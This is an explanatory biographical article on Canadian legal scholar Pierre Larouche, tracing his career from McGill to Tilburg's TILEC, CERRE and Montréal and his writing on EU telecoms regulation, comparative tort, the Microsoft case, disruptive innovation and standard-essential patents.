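# Pierre Larouche: legal career and writings, from Tilburg to the Université de Montréal

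## Legal training and first work in European law, 1986 to 2002

Pierre Larouche is a Canadian legal scholar who works on competition law, economic regulation and civil liability. Competition law is the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. Civil liability, which common lawyers call tort, determines who must pay when one person harms another. Larouche has been professor of law and innovation at the Université de Montréal since 2017. Before that, he spent fifteen years as professor of competition law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where he co-founded a research centre in law and economics. *Pierre Larouche*, a profile published by CERRE, the Brussels think tank on regulation where he is a research fellow, describes his work as centred on economic governance (the laws, institutions and private rules that steer economic activity) and on the difficulties that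 complex phenomena such as innovation pose for law. His career is of interest mainly because he has studied those difficulties in a series of technologies, from the telephone networks of the 1990s to digital platforms and, in his latest papers, artificial intelligence.

### Training in Canada, Germany and Brussels

Larouche studied at McGill University in Montreal from 1986 to 1990 and earned two law degrees, one in civil law and one in common law. The combination suits Quebec, where private law rests on a civil code of French descent. The rest of Canada follows the English common law, in which judges develop much of the law case by case. Geneviève Saumier and Marie-Eve Arbour, two Quebec law professors who in 2024 supported his candidacy for the AIDC, the international academy of comparative law, describe the McGill programme as teaching law comparatively. Students there learned early that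 two legal systems can reach similar results through quite different concepts.

He joined the Quebec bar in 1991 and spent the following year as law clerk to Justice Charles Gonthier at the Supreme Court of Canada. Clerks research the law for a judge, and this court hears appeals from Quebec and the common law provinces, so the job required both halves of his degree. In a letter of support that is generous throughout, Saumier and Arbour rank Gonthier among the great comparatists in the court's history. Larouche's first publications date from these years and deal with Canadian law: an annual chronicle of constitutional law, written with A.L.C. de Mestral, and a 1991 article on abuse of procedure in the *Canadian Bar Review*. He continued to write on constitutional law for most of the decade, reporting on Canada for a French-language yearbook on subjects such as political parties and religion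 in schools.

Larouche added German law to his training with a master's degree in comparative law at the University of Bonn (1992-1993). German private law is also codified, but its drafters worked with more abstract categories than the French, and a lawyer trained on a French-style code has to learn it as a separate system. Larouche is fluent in German and Dutch as well as French and English, which mattered for his later comparative work.

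From 1993 to 1996 he practised in Brussels as an associate at the law firm Stibbe Simont Monahan Duhot. His curriculum vitae in the AIDC file lists his main fields there as EU competition law, EU telecommunications law, international trade law, environmental law and general EU law. This work moved him from constitutional to economic questions and from national to EU law. It also led to publications, including a book on the environment and Europe that he co-wrote in 1994 and a 1997 article with M. Bronckers on telecommunications services and the World Trade Organization.

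Maastricht University hired Larouche in 1996 as a research associate at its METRO institute, a post with no teaching duties. In 1999 he became associate professor and postdoctoral researcher, with two fifths of his time for research. He completed his doctorate, on EU telecommunications law after liberalisation, in 2000. His supervisors were Bruno de Witte and Walter van Gerven, who had been a professor at Leuven and Advocate General at the European Court of Justice. Under van Gerven, Larouche worked simultaneously on a book on competition law and regulation in European telecommunications and a comparative casebook on tort. Both were large projects, and both came out in 2000.

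### Competition law and sector-specific regulation

The first project concerned the boundary between competition law and sector-specific regulation, both of which Larouche had practised. Competition law applies across the economy, and authorities mostly apply it case by case, after the conduct has occurred. Sector-specific regulation sets rules in advance for one industry, such as telecommunications, and a specialised authority applies them. In *EC and US*, a later comparison of the European and American approaches, Larouche points out that telecommunications, post and energy typically count as "regulated" industries, but that the firms in them also tend to meet the basic conditions for competition law to apply. The same conduct by a firm can therefore fall under both.

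A former telephone monopoly might own the only line into most homes. A newcomer wants to sell calls and internet access but could not expect to earn back the cost of laying a second set of lines. It asks to rent the existing ones, and the former monopoly refuses.

A competition authority can act once the refusal has happened. In the EU, it relies on the ban on abuse of dominance, now in Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers firms with great market power that shut out rivals or exploit customers. The authority has to define the market, show that the firm dominates it, and show that the refusal is an abuse. The last step is hard because the law normally lets a firm choose its trading partners. In *Bronner* (1998), a dispute about home delivery of newspapers in Austria, the Court of Justice set a demanding test: the rival must be unable to do without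 the facility, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from that rival, and the owner must have no objective justification. If the authority proves its case, it can fine the firm and order it to open the network. By then the newcomer may have left the market, and the authority still has to work out a fair rent.

Once a regulator has established that a firm holds enough market power, it can order the firm to rent out its lines on published terms, without waiting for a refusal or proving wrongdoing. It can also base the rent on cost, set deadlines for connecting customers and require separate accounts for the network business. The EU legislature took this approach to local telephone lines in a regulation of December 2000. The newcomer benefits from knowing its costs before it invests. But the regulator can get the price wrong, and if the rent is too low, nobody has a reason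 to build a new network. Such rules can also stay in force after the problem that justified them has gone.

The choice between these instruments hardly arose under the old state monopolies, since no newcomer had a right to enter. The EU opened telecommunications in stages during the 1990s, and most member states had to admit full competition from January 1998. Former monopolies now faced rivals who depended on them, new national regulators had duties to impose, and competition authorities had powers they had seldom used in this industry. Nobody had settled whether the regulators or the competition authorities should give way, or whether sector rules were a temporary aid that competition law would replace. Larouche took up parts of this problem in a 1999 conference paper, whose title asked whether competition law can "deliver" access to resources, and in a 2000 paper on how to define markets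 in air transport and telecommunications.

Competition law and telecoms regulation later overlapped in a case against Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent. A firm that has to rent its lines to rivals can still keep them out through its prices. Suppose it charges rivals €12 a month for a line and sells its own customers a subscription over the same line for €11. An equally efficient rival would lose money on every customer who bought only the subscription. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom for one in 2003, and the company objected that the German regulator, RegTP, had already dealt with its charges.

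That defence failed in the EU's lower court. Jones Day's law-firm note *ECJ Advocate General Seeks to Affirm Judgment in Margin Squeeze Case* (2010) explains that the judges found Deutsche Telekom still had enough room to end the squeeze or at least reduce it. They also held that competition law could apply despite the regulator's earlier intervention, because RegTP applied national telecommunications law, which may have different aims. The company appealed. In April 2010 an Advocate General, an independent lawyer who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, suggested that the Court dismiss the appeal, according to MLex's *Court of Justice* (2010), and the Court did so that October. A firm that obeys its regulator can thus still break competition law if it had some freedom over its prices. The final answer came seven years after the fine, which shows how slow control after the event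 can be.

### The Ius Commune Casebooks and *Tort Law*

The second project was the Ius Commune casebooks. *Ius commune* is the Latin name for the body of learned law, largely Roman in origin, that jurists across much of Europe shared before the national codes. In *A Common Law for Europe*, an article published a year after the tort casebook, van Gerven (2001) argued that the European Community and the European Convention on Human Rights were together producing a new common legal order, and that lawyers therefore had to work towards a new *ius commune*. The casebooks were his practical contribution to that work. Ammodo, which funded a later volume, names him as the project's initiator on its page *Ius Commune Casebook Project* and describes that volume as a joint venture of the Maastricht and Leuven law faculties. According to Maastricht University, the main aim is to let scholars and students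 across Europe and beyond study the same leading cases and materials.

An instalment on tort came out in 1998, with 494 pages on the interests that tort law protects. The full *Tort Law*, by van Gerven, Jeremy Lever and Larouche, followed in 2000 with 969 pages and another 99 of tables and front matter. Its nine chapters start with the functions of tort law, go on to fault, causation, liability for employees, defective products, defences and remedies, and end with the case law of the European courts. Most of the material comes from English, French and German law. Dutch, Belgian, Italian and Nordic law are included where they offer something different. There was not enough room for all the cases, so the table of contents refers readers to the internet for a good part of them.

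Ingeborg Schwenzer's *Book Review* (2000) describes how a section of the 1998 instalment is organised. An introductory note explains the setting in each country. Abridged judgments follow, each with a summary of the facts, a precise statement of the holding, and notes that place the decision among other cases and scholarly writing. A comparative overview closes the section. Schwenzer thought the editing good enough to make even French judgments accessible, which foreign readers often find hard to follow in the original.

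Three of the cases, each involving a damaged power cable, show what the method can do. In *Spartan Steel*, the English Court of Appeal let a factory recover for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on further batches it could not melt while the power was off. In 1958, the German Federal Court of Justice rejected a factory's claim for lost production because it held that cutting a cable is not an interference aimed at the business itself. French law, which the book illustrates with a 1972 decision of the Conseil d'État, has no general rule against recovering purely financial loss, but requires the damage to be certain and direct. A student who compares the three cases can see that the legal systems differ more over which losses deserve protection than over careless digging, and that each has its own way of limiting the number of claims.

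Larouche set out the theory in *Ius Commune Casebooks for the Common Law of Europe* (2000). He expected a common law of Europe to emerge from the bottom up. The method is functionalist, in that it starts from a practical problem and compares how each system solves it, whatever the rule is called. He also wanted law teaching to concentrate on underlying principles rather than the letter of the rules. How far this differs from harmonisation is open to argument. The aim stated in the foreword to the 1998 volume is to "uncover the common roots of the different legal systems, not to unify them", yet a generation of lawyers trained in common principles would presumably find unification easier. The search for common principles also has a direct use in EU law, because the treaties require the Court of Justice to decide damages claims against EU institutions by the general principles common to the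 laws of the member states.

Schwenzer raised the more practical concern that almost every law faculty taught its own national law and left comparative law to an optional course of two to four hours a week, far too little time for material of this depth. She called the casebook visionary, partly because the curriculum for it did not yet exist. Larouche took over as chair of the series' management committee in 2001, a year before he left for Tilburg.

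### Citations in court

Biographies of Larouche regularly mention that high courts have cited him. CERRE's biography and a 2019 one from Montréal, *Pierre Larouche*, both name the European Court of Justice and the UK Supreme Court. His own curriculum vitae in the AIDC file lists three citations at the Court of Justice, with "Advocate-General" in brackets, and two by the UK Supreme Court. For the Court of Justice, "cited by Advocates General" is the safer wording, because an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and Advocates General cite scholars freely, whereas the Court's own judgments hardly ever do.

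None of these documents names a case. One British citation can be traced to the House of Lords' decision in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). If this is one of the two that Larouche counts, he has used the court's newer name, since the Supreme Court replaced the House of Lords as the country's highest court in 2009.

The case joined three claims over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust. Each man had breathed in the dust in more than one job. Arthur Fairchild, who died in 1996 aged 60, had worked around asbestos for different firms, and medical experts could not determine which exposure had caused the disease. Under the "but for" test that English law normally applies, a claimant must prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's breach of duty. Each defendant could point to the other exposures, so the Court of Appeal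 had held that the claims failed against all of them. The Law Lords unanimously reversed that result.

The British Asbestos Newsletter mentions Australia, Austria, Canada, Germany, Greece, Italy, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the legal systems the judges reviewed. *Tort Law* was one of their sources. The headnote in a Canadian series of law reports, *Fairchild Estate v. Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd. et al* (2002), lists the book under the longer title also used in Academia Europaea's list of van Gerven's publications, *Walter van Gerven*, and links it to six paragraphs of the judgment, three by Lord Bingham and three by Lord Rodger. The cited pages include the whole section of the causation chapter on harm where nobody can identify the actual wrongdoer, and much of the comparative overview that follows. The section covers a French hunting accident, a German case about a fall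 on a rough track, and the Dutch litigation by women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy. The French case is cited in two of the same paragraphs as the book, and the Dutch case in one, so the two judges very probably found these decisions through the casebook.

It supported the point that other legal systems had faced the same problem and did not always deny the victim compensation. Lord Bingham concluded that most of the systems he had surveyed would not have rejected such a claim because of the uncertainty, though he added that the number of foreign systems taking that view could not decide English law. Van Gerven had intended the series to be used this way, and a court did so two years after publication. Larouche shares the credit with two co-authors, and it is for his work on tort, not competition law.

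The second British judgment and the three Advocate General opinions have not been found. Saumier and Arbour write in the AIDC file that both the British court and the Court of Justice cited *Tort Law*, but they do not name any cases either. Their account suggests that at least one of the opinions also concerned liability.

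## The Tilburg professorship, TILEC and CERRE

Tilburg University appointed Larouche professor of competition law in 2002, and he held the chair until 2017. He had two fifths of his time for research, as in Maastricht. According to his curriculum vitae in the AIDC file, he also developed and ran a new master's programme in international business law from 2002 to 2007, and he headed the department of European and international public law from 2003 to 2005.

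New professors in the Netherlands usually present their field in a public inaugural lecture. Larouche gave his, *The role of the market in economic regulation*, on 14 November 2003, and the printed text runs to 38 pages. Two weeks later, he and two colleagues published an article on a related question, how much regulation the Dutch postal market would need once competitors could enter it freely. They wrote it at TILEC, the research centre he was then setting up.

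### Building TILEC

TILEC, the Tilburg Law and Economics Center, studies economic governance and belongs jointly to the university's law school and its school of economics and management. According to TILEC's own history, written for its fifteenth anniversary, the centre grew out of an informal gathering of legal scholars and economists who were curious about competition and how markets work. Larouche directed it with the economist Eric van Damme, who had led CentER, the university's economics research institute, in the 1990s. Van Damme's Tilburg University profile page, *Eric Damme, van*, lists auctions, competition policy and the regulation of telecommunications, electricity and post among his interests.

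The two directors began with what Larouche's CV calls a limited amount of "venture funding" from the university, then sought money elsewhere. According to the CV, which does not date the figures, the centre grew to more than 40 members and a budget of €1.5 million a year, with research councils and "public/private sponsors" as the main outside sources. The Dutch research council, for example, funded Larouche's projects on the institutions of competition and telecommunications law (2004-2008) and on public services in EU law (2008-2012). The EU financed a group, which he chaired, that examined the economic effects of draft common rules for European contract law.

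Companies paid for specific studies and sometimes for research in general. Science Business reported that Microsoft had agreed to support TILEC's research for four years. Microsoft had an obvious interest in a centre for competition law, since the European Commission fined it for abuse of dominance in 2004.

Larouche and van Damme founded TILEC together. CERRE's profile of Larouche describes him as the founder, but the Montréal biography has "co-founded", and his own CV credits van Damme equally. Van Damme's profile also lists him as director for the same years as Larouche, 2002 to 2011.

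The dates also conflict slightly, because the university says TILEC started in 2003, a year after the directorships began. Most likely the two men started work in 2002 and the schools formally set up the centre the year after. Larouche's CV lists two TILEC discussion papers from 2002, but the numbered series in RePEc, an index of economics papers, begins in 2003 with his paper on what had gone wrong in European telecommunications.

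TILEC passed its first evaluation in 2005, and the two schools renewed their agreement for 2007 to 2011. TILEC received a second positive evaluation in 2011, the year Larouche and van Damme stepped down. The university made it a Center of Excellence in 2013. Larouche writes in his CV that he and van Damme "built up a Centre of Excellence". Most of the work that earned the title was done under them, but TILEC received it two years after they stepped down. A third evaluation, in 2017, placed TILEC among the global leaders in law and economics.

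### Lawyers and economists on the postal market

TILEC describes its members as legal scholars and economists who are willing to learn from each other. Its early reports on the postal market are examples of this approach. TPG Post, the former state monopoly, commissioned the first, *Op weg naar een vrije postmarkt* ("Towards a liberalized postal market", 2003), which is 94 pages long and in Dutch. The short article of November 2003 summarises it under the same title.

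At that time TPG still had a legal monopoly on letters under 100 grams, up to a price limit. In return, it had to collect and deliver mail nationwide six days a week, a duty known as the universal service. The government planned to open the whole market in 2007 if Britain and Germany did the same. It had to decide what would happen to the universal service, whether TPG should carry its rivals' mail, and who should control stamp prices.

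De Bijl, van Damme and Larouche (2003), in *Op weg naar een vrije postmarkt*, wanted the government to find out first whether people needed six deliveries a week, since many customers care more about knowing the day of delivery than about the number of rounds. If a universal service was still necessary, firms should bid for the contract. The bids reveal the cost, so a regulator does not have to calculate a fair tariff.

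The article also defended TPG against the charge of excessive profit. The Dutch competition authority and the telecoms and postal regulator had found that TPG earned 32.5 per cent on its capital in 2001, when its capital cost it only 9.5 per cent. De Bijl and colleagues replied with a simple model. Two firms sell the same product at constant unit costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the first is cheaper. If they compete on price, the first firm can serve the whole market by charging just under *c*₂. Its profit is then

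π = D(*c*₂) × (*c*₂ − *c*₁),

where D(*c*₂) is the quantity that customers buy at that price. The return on capital is π/K, with K for the capital invested. K does not affect the price or the profit, so the return can be as high as one likes if the business needs little capital. A firm that earns €10 million on €100 million of capital makes 10 per cent. With €20 million of capital and the same prices, it makes 50 per cent. Post depends mainly on labour, so a high return on capital is weak evidence that stamps are too expensive.

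The argument works against the measure the regulators had used, but it does not show that TPG's profit was reasonable. The article claims only that excess profit remained unproven. The model also assumes a rival whose costs limit the price, whereas the law still reserved 48 per cent of addressed mail to TPG.

A second TILEC study, in June 2005, dealt with access in more detail. The question was whether the law should force the incumbent to accept competitors' mail at a late stage, for example after sorting, and deliver it at a regulated price. Deutsche Post World Net and TNT (formerly TPG) paid for the study. *Regulating Access to Stimulate Competition in Postal Markets?* (De Bijl, van Damme and Larouche, 2006) is a book chapter based on it.

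The legal part of the chapter sets out the conditions that would have to be met to justify such a duty. Under competition law, the main authority was *Bronner*, in which a newspaper publisher with a small circulation had to show that a second delivery system would be unprofitable even with a circulation as large as its rival's. For regulation in advance, the chapter uses the European Commission's test for telecommunications markets, which allows regulation only if barriers to entry are high and lasting, competition is unlikely to develop behind them, and competition law cannot deal with the problem alone. Both tests depend on whether the postal market has substantial barriers to entry, a factual question that lawyers cannot answer by themselves.

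The economic part addresses that question. Delivery gets cheaper per letter as volume grows, because the postman walks the same street whether he carries one letter for it or ten. Economists often call such an industry a natural monopoly. De Bijl and colleagues argue that newcomers stay out of a market because they would have to spend large sums they cannot recover if they fail, as with a second railway line, and not because of economies of scale. A postal entrant has few such costs, because it can begin in one city, deliver twice a week and take only mail that large senders have already sorted by computer. In the Netherlands, 500 to 600 senders accounted for half of all mail.

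How much of the market an entrant needs before its unit costs match the incumbent's was harder to establish. The chapter brings together estimates that lie far apart:

| Country | Delivery days per week | Market share needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 15% |
| United States | 2 | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | about 30% |
| United Kingdom | 6 | about 50% |
| Netherlands | 2 | 3% |
| Netherlands | 6 | 10% |

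The American figures are already based on an entrant whose costs are half the incumbent's, and the British figures come from a model built by Royal Mail, the British incumbent. Because the estimates were largely inconclusive, the chapter turns to actual entrants. Sandd and SelektMail each had about 2.5 per cent of the Dutch market in 2004 and said they were profitable. CityMail had 7.5 per cent in Sweden and also appeared to be profitable.

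Because the chapter finds no substantial barriers, it concludes that neither *Bronner* nor the telecommunications test supports a general duty to give access. Competition law would still forbid a dominant postal company to discriminate, so a rival that sorts its mail and brings it in bulk should get the same rebates as a bank that does so. The chapter argues that anything beyond that should be left to negotiation, since cheap regulated access would discourage entrants from building their own delivery networks.

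Each discipline has a clear role, and the recommendation needed both. But the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The evidence comes from a few young companies, some of them judged by their own statements, and other researchers cited in the chapter thought regulated access might be necessary for competition on any scale. The Dutch market also did not stay competitive. In 2019 PostNL, the successor to TNT's mail business, took over Sandd after letter volumes had fallen steeply for years.

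The sponsors had reason to like the results on access and, in 2003, on profits. The proposal to put the universal service out to tender was less welcome to TPG, and Deutsche Post was a newcomer in the Netherlands. Both publications name the companies that paid, so readers can allow for the sponsors' interest, but they cannot tell whether a study with other funding would have weighed the evidence the same way.

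### Policy advice, the Bachelor Global Law and doctoral students

Larouche also advised public bodies directly. In 2001 he and the economist Martin Cave wrote up the conclusions of a working party on the new EU telecommunications rules at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. In 2007 he became special advisor to Viviane Reding, the European Commissioner for the information society, on the reform of those rules. The Commission presented its proposals that November. CERRE says his works have influenced EU policy on electronic communications, but his CV lists the appointment in one line without describing his advice, so no particular part of the reform can be traced to him.

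His largest teaching project at Tilburg was the Bachelor Global Law. He was its director of studies from 2010 to 2014 and took it from concept to launch in three years. The first students started in September 2013. Saumier and Arbour report that he regards it as his greatest achievement in comparative law and that it attracts hundreds of students from many countries.

The programme reverses the usual order, which Schwenzer had criticised, of teaching national law first and foreign law later. It is based on the idea that a common body of legal ideas and knowledge exists worldwide and that national laws are expressions of it. For instance, a student would first learn why a legal system might limit compensation for purely financial loss, and then study the English, German and French rules as different ways of doing so. Larouche co-taught the programme's tort course.

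The idea is easier to defend for legal problems and arguments than for legal answers, as the casebook's power-cable cases show. Graduates who want to practise must also qualify under a national system. But a lawyer who works with several systems benefits from seeing the common problem first, and Larouche himself had been trained in much the same way.

Fifteen of his doctoral students defended their theses between 2005 and 2017, and two of them are important for his later writing. Alexandre de Streel's 2006 thesis was on the relationship between competition law and sector regulation in European electronic communications, the subject of Larouche's own first book. He and Larouche have since written together on digital networks, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's 2022 regulation of the largest platforms) and disruptive innovation. Ilse van der Haar, who finished in 2008, wrote on technological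 neutrality, the principle that law should not favour, freeze or steer particular technologies. She and Larouche had already produced a 90-page study of European media policy in 2005. Larouche returned to her thesis subject much later, in a paper on the EU's AI Act.

### CERRE and its funding

While still at TILEC, Larouche joined the leadership of the new Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank that Bruno Liebhaberg, a former adviser to Commission President Jacques Delors, founded in Brussels in 2010. Liebhaberg (2025) recalls in *15 years of CERRE* that he wanted companies and regulators to work with academics from several disciplines on rules that served consumers and still left room for investment. CERRE publishes reports and recommendations and holds public conferences and closed meetings with officials.

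Todesco's *Bocconi among the founders of CERRE* lists 13 founding members, of which seven were operators, including the telecoms company Belgacom and the electricity grid operator Elia, four were regulators, including Britain's Ofcom, and two were universities. CERRE began with four academic directors. Larouche was joint academic director in 2010-2011 and again from 2013 to 2015, and is now a research fellow there. His CERRE reports in those years included one on court review of regulators' decisions (2011), one on how independent and accountable regulators are (2012) and a code of conduct for regulatory authorities (2014).

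CERRE is funded by membership fees and payments for projects, which made up about 40 and 60 per cent of its funding respectively, according to CERRE (2021). By 2024 fees had risen to 46 per cent of revenue, according to CERRE's current independence policy. Regulators pay fees but do not sponsor projects. Companies and public institutions sponsor them, according to CERRE's brochure *Shaping Policy and Regulation for Competitive and Green Democracies* (2026). Firms therefore help pay for research on the rules that bind them, and the obvious worry is that the research will favour them.

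Several of CERRE's rules address this worry. Companies and regulators have equal rights as members, and each report must name its sponsors. Sponsors may comment on a draft, but only through CERRE's staff. The authors must consider every comment but are free to reject it. A senior academic reviews each report before publication. CERRE also relies on the mix of its members, because a project's steering committee usually includes firms with opposing interests.

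These rules protect a report's conclusions better than they protect the choice of its subject. Members can propose projects, comment on their scope and supply data, and the brochure presents this as a reason to join. Opposing interests don't help where the companies agree, for instance that a duty costs too much. CERRE's *FAQs* list companies, public authorities and university centres as membership categories, but don't mention consumer associations, which might object in such a case. None of this shows that a sponsor has changed a finding, and a think tank without industry members would have less access to the facts about costs and networks that regulation depends on.

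CERRE began requiring its academics to declare conflicts of interest on 1 October 2021, after Larouche's terms as director had ended. The rule covers his more recent work there, including a 2023 report on European standardisation and the papers on AI.

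## Main publications on competition, regulation and innovation

### Telecommunications after liberalisation

Larouche turned his doctorate into *Competition Law and Regulation in European Telecommunications* (2000), a 466-page book on how to govern the industry once any firm could enter it. In it, he tested the claim that competition law would eventually replace sector-specific rules, and rejected it.

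The book follows EU telecommunications law through four stages, from the state monopolies to full competition. The Commission opened parts of the market using an unusual power in what was then Article 86 of the EC Treaty, which let it issue directives to member states about public firms and firms with exclusive rights without waiting for the Council or the Parliament. Larouche asks whether this method is still valid after liberalisation, since the article applies to privileges granted by the state and few of these remain in a liberalised market.

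Competition law had meanwhile taken on tasks once regarded as regulatory. Larouche pays particular attention to three tools that the EU developed or stretched in the 1990s. The first is the essential facilities doctrine, the duty to share at issue in *Bronner*. The second is a broad principle of non-discrimination, which obliges a network owner to treat rivals as well as it treats its own retail business. The third is control of cross-subsidies, which prevents a firm from using profits from monopoly services to pay for low prices where it has competitors.

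All three need continuing supervision, for instance to check that the retail business gets the same terms and to divide the cost of a shared cable between the services that use it. A competition authority that works case by case is badly placed to do this every year.

Larouche argues for long-term sector-specific regulation with a precise mandate to ensure that telecommunications as a whole can serve as a foundation for economic and social life. In his view, regulation has a purpose even when no firm is dominant, because customers of competing telephone companies still need to be able to call each other.

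New Zealand had tried the opposite policy, opening its telecommunications market in 1989 without a sector regulator and relying on competition law to govern network access. The new entrant Clear and the former monopoly Telecom then litigated the terms of interconnection up to the Privy Council in London, which ruled for Telecom in 1994 but did not set a price. In 2001 New Zealand created a telecommunications commissioner.

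That history supports Larouche on the limits of competition law, but the EU's own history is more mixed. Its 2002 reform tied most duties to market power, and much of the regulation proved temporary. The Commission's list of markets that might need regulation in advance shrank from 18 in 2003 to two in 2020. The duties that apply whether or not a firm is dominant, such as negotiating interconnection, have lasted, and they are close to the permanent core of regulation he had in mind.

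### The Microsoft case

In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance in two ways. It had refused to give makers of rival server software, such as Sun and Novell, the information their products needed to work smoothly with Windows. It had also built its media player into Windows, which disadvantaged competing players such as RealPlayer. The Commission ordered Microsoft to release the information and to offer a version of Windows without the player. The Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, upheld the decision in 2007.

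Microsoft argued that a duty to share its technology would reduce its incentive to invest in it. The Commission compared the effect on Microsoft's incentives with the effect on innovation across the industry, and concluded that the industry would gain more than Microsoft would lose. Nobody can measure either effect, and the comparison tends to favour disclosure because the technology has one owner and many potential users.

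The court avoided this weighing by relying on earlier judgments, under which a refusal to license intellectual property is unlawful only if, among other things, it keeps a new product off the market. The court read that condition broadly and held that Microsoft's conduct met it.

In "The European Microsoft case at the crossroads of competition policy and innovation", a TILEC paper of May 2008 that the *Antitrust Law Journal* published in 2009, Larouche criticised the court's judgment. He thought it covered the facts at length but contained too little legal analysis, and he objected that the court had decided the case on grounds the Commission had not argued. His main point concerned the kind of innovation at stake. Firms that compete *in* a market sell similar products and mostly improve them in small steps, while firms that compete *for* a market try to replace the leader, which he thought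 more likely to produce a breakthrough. The court had protected the first kind of competition, since Sun and Novell wanted to sell server software that worked with Windows. Larouche thought it should have asked whether Microsoft had shut out the second, though he acknowledged that it was not clear which kind is worth more.

J. Thomas Rosch, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered him at a symposium at McGill that October. In *Some Views on the European Microsoft Case*, Rosch (2008) called the criticisms "tempered and moderate" but rejected most of them. He argued that the two kinds of competition are hard to separate, because small improvements may lead to breakthroughs, and that an authority that looked only for lost breakthroughs would become too timid. He added that neither the European courts nor the US Supreme Court had ever made liability depend on the distinction. Rosch,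 who had been a litigator for forty years, also saw nothing wrong with a court deciding on narrow grounds and filling its judgment with facts, because such judgments are harder to overturn.

They also disagreed about the efficiency defence. Larouche worried that once an authority has shown harm to competition, a firm can hardly ever prove that its conduct was efficient enough to outweigh it. Rosch agreed that this was probably true in many cases but was less troubled, since American merger law places the same heavy burden on merging firms.

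Others were much harsher about the judgment than Larouche was. Spulber (2007), in *Competition Policy in Europe*, predicted that firms would become reluctant to add features to their products and to undertake expensive research.

Larouche later moved some way towards Rosch's position. In *Will the Digital Markets Act Kill Innovation in Europe?*, Larouche and de Streel (2021) observe that EU enforcement since Microsoft has protected incremental innovation without ever saying so, and accept that the Commission cannot be faulted for protecting it. The main point that remains from the 2009 criticism is that an authority should be open about the choice.

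### Disruptive innovation and existing markets

The remedies in the Microsoft case achieved little. Microsoft charged the same price for Windows with and without the media player, so hardly anyone wanted the reduced version. Larouche and de Streel (2023) note in *Disruptive Innovation and Antitrust* that Sun, Novell and RealPlayer failed to remain competitive and that no other firm used the decision to take their place. Microsoft still became less of a threat, because people began using browsers and phones for things they had previously done in Windows programs.

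By then, Larouche had been writing for several years about innovation as a general problem for law. The title of a 2015 article with Anna Butenko, "Regulation for Innovativeness or Regulation of Innovation?", contrasts two tasks that lawmakers easily confuse. A research subsidy encourages inventions of any kind, while a rule about drones near airports deals with an invention that already exists. Competition authorities face a further difficulty because they must judge a market that an invention may be about to change. Larouche and de Streel began to work on this problem in a background note for the OECD that same year.

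Disruptive innovation starts outside an industry's established products and customers and later displaces its leading firms. The term comes from Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who wanted to know why well-run companies fail. Makers of home video equipment, for example, moved from tape to DVD and then to Blu-ray, giving their customers better pictures and sound each time. Early streaming was blurred and unreliable, but some viewers cared more that it needed no disc and was available anywhere. As networks improved, streaming became good enough for almost everyone, and the disc makers were left with a niche product, partly because they had listened carefully to their customers.

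A competition authority would have had trouble foreseeing that streaming would compete with DVDs. It normally begins by defining the relevant market, often by asking whether enough customers would switch to another product if the price rose by 5 or 10 per cent. In the early years, few DVD buyers would have switched to streaming, so the authority would have left streaming out of the market and given it no share. If a DVD company had bought a streaming firm, the deal would have looked harmless because the two did not yet compete.

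In *Platforms, Disruptive Innovation, and Competition on the Market*, Larouche (2020) calls the missing element competition *on* the market, in which firms compete over where the market's boundaries lie and which position in it matters most. An analysis that fixes those boundaries at the start cannot capture this. In 2009 he had wanted the court to pay attention to competition *for* the market, but it now seems rare to him in practice, and he finds that neither Windows nor Google's search engine fits the model.

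Sometimes a market becomes less important even though its boundaries stay the same. Windows still had around 80 per cent of the market for PC operating systems in December 2019, but most software developers no longer depended on it because their programs ran on the web. That share would therefore overstate Microsoft's power.

Larouche argues that authorities should be careful about intervening against a dominant firm where innovation is central, because new technology did more than enforcement to limit Microsoft and the chipmaker Intel. He thinks they should be stricter, however, about anything that stops a disruptor from getting started. Larouche and de Streel divide an established firm's defences into blocking, copying and buying. Blocking usually means refusing access to something the newcomer needs. For example, a film studio could have withheld its films from streaming services.

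Larouche's example of buying is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European authorities approved in 2014 because the two firms overlapped very little. He considers the approval one of the most misguided decisions of recent years. Facebook paid $19 billion, far more than a deal with so little synergy would justify. Larouche explains the price by arguing that WhatsApp held the best collection of social network data outside Facebook, and that anyone who wanted to disrupt Facebook would have needed such data.

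Later events support only part of this. In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case over the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases, largely because Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The market's boundaries had moved, as one would expect from Larouche's theory. But TikTok mainly shows videos by strangers and depended little on knowing who a user's friends are, so WhatsApp's data was not essential to every challenger.

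The case for caution also has a weakness, because it relies on a few famous firms judged with hindsight, and nobody knows what those firms would have done without the lawsuits. Larouche and de Streel concede that the American remedies may have sped up Internet Explorer's decline. If the litigation also made Microsoft hesitate to obstruct Google, enforcement contributed to the disruption. Users of a dominant product may also pay too much for a decade before a disruptor arrives.

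Hemphill (2019), in *Disruptive Incumbents*, reaches similar results with existing American law. He would prohibit a platform from buying a young company that might grow into a rival, treating the purchase as an unlawful way to acquire or keep a monopoly. He would be more cautious about established firms that bring new competition to a neighbouring market. This approach has an advantage in court because it does not need a third form of competition. Larouche's theory better explains why a firm with no overlapping products may be a threat. But Larouche concedes that authorities cannot foresee a particular disruption and can at most judge whether an industry is prone to it. In 2020 he wrote that the tools for doing so still had to be developed.

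### Standards and unavoidable patents

Innovation can also depend on firms agreeing on a technical standard, such as 4G, which allows any phone to work on any network. Larouche's CV in the AIDC file lists six articles and chapters on such standards, published between 2014 and 2022.

A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Before engineers settle on a design, they can choose another solution if the patent owner asks too much. Afterwards, every manufacturer using the standard needs a licence, and the owner could demand far more than the invention was worth when there were alternatives. Standards bodies therefore usually ask participants to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but the promise doesn't set a price.

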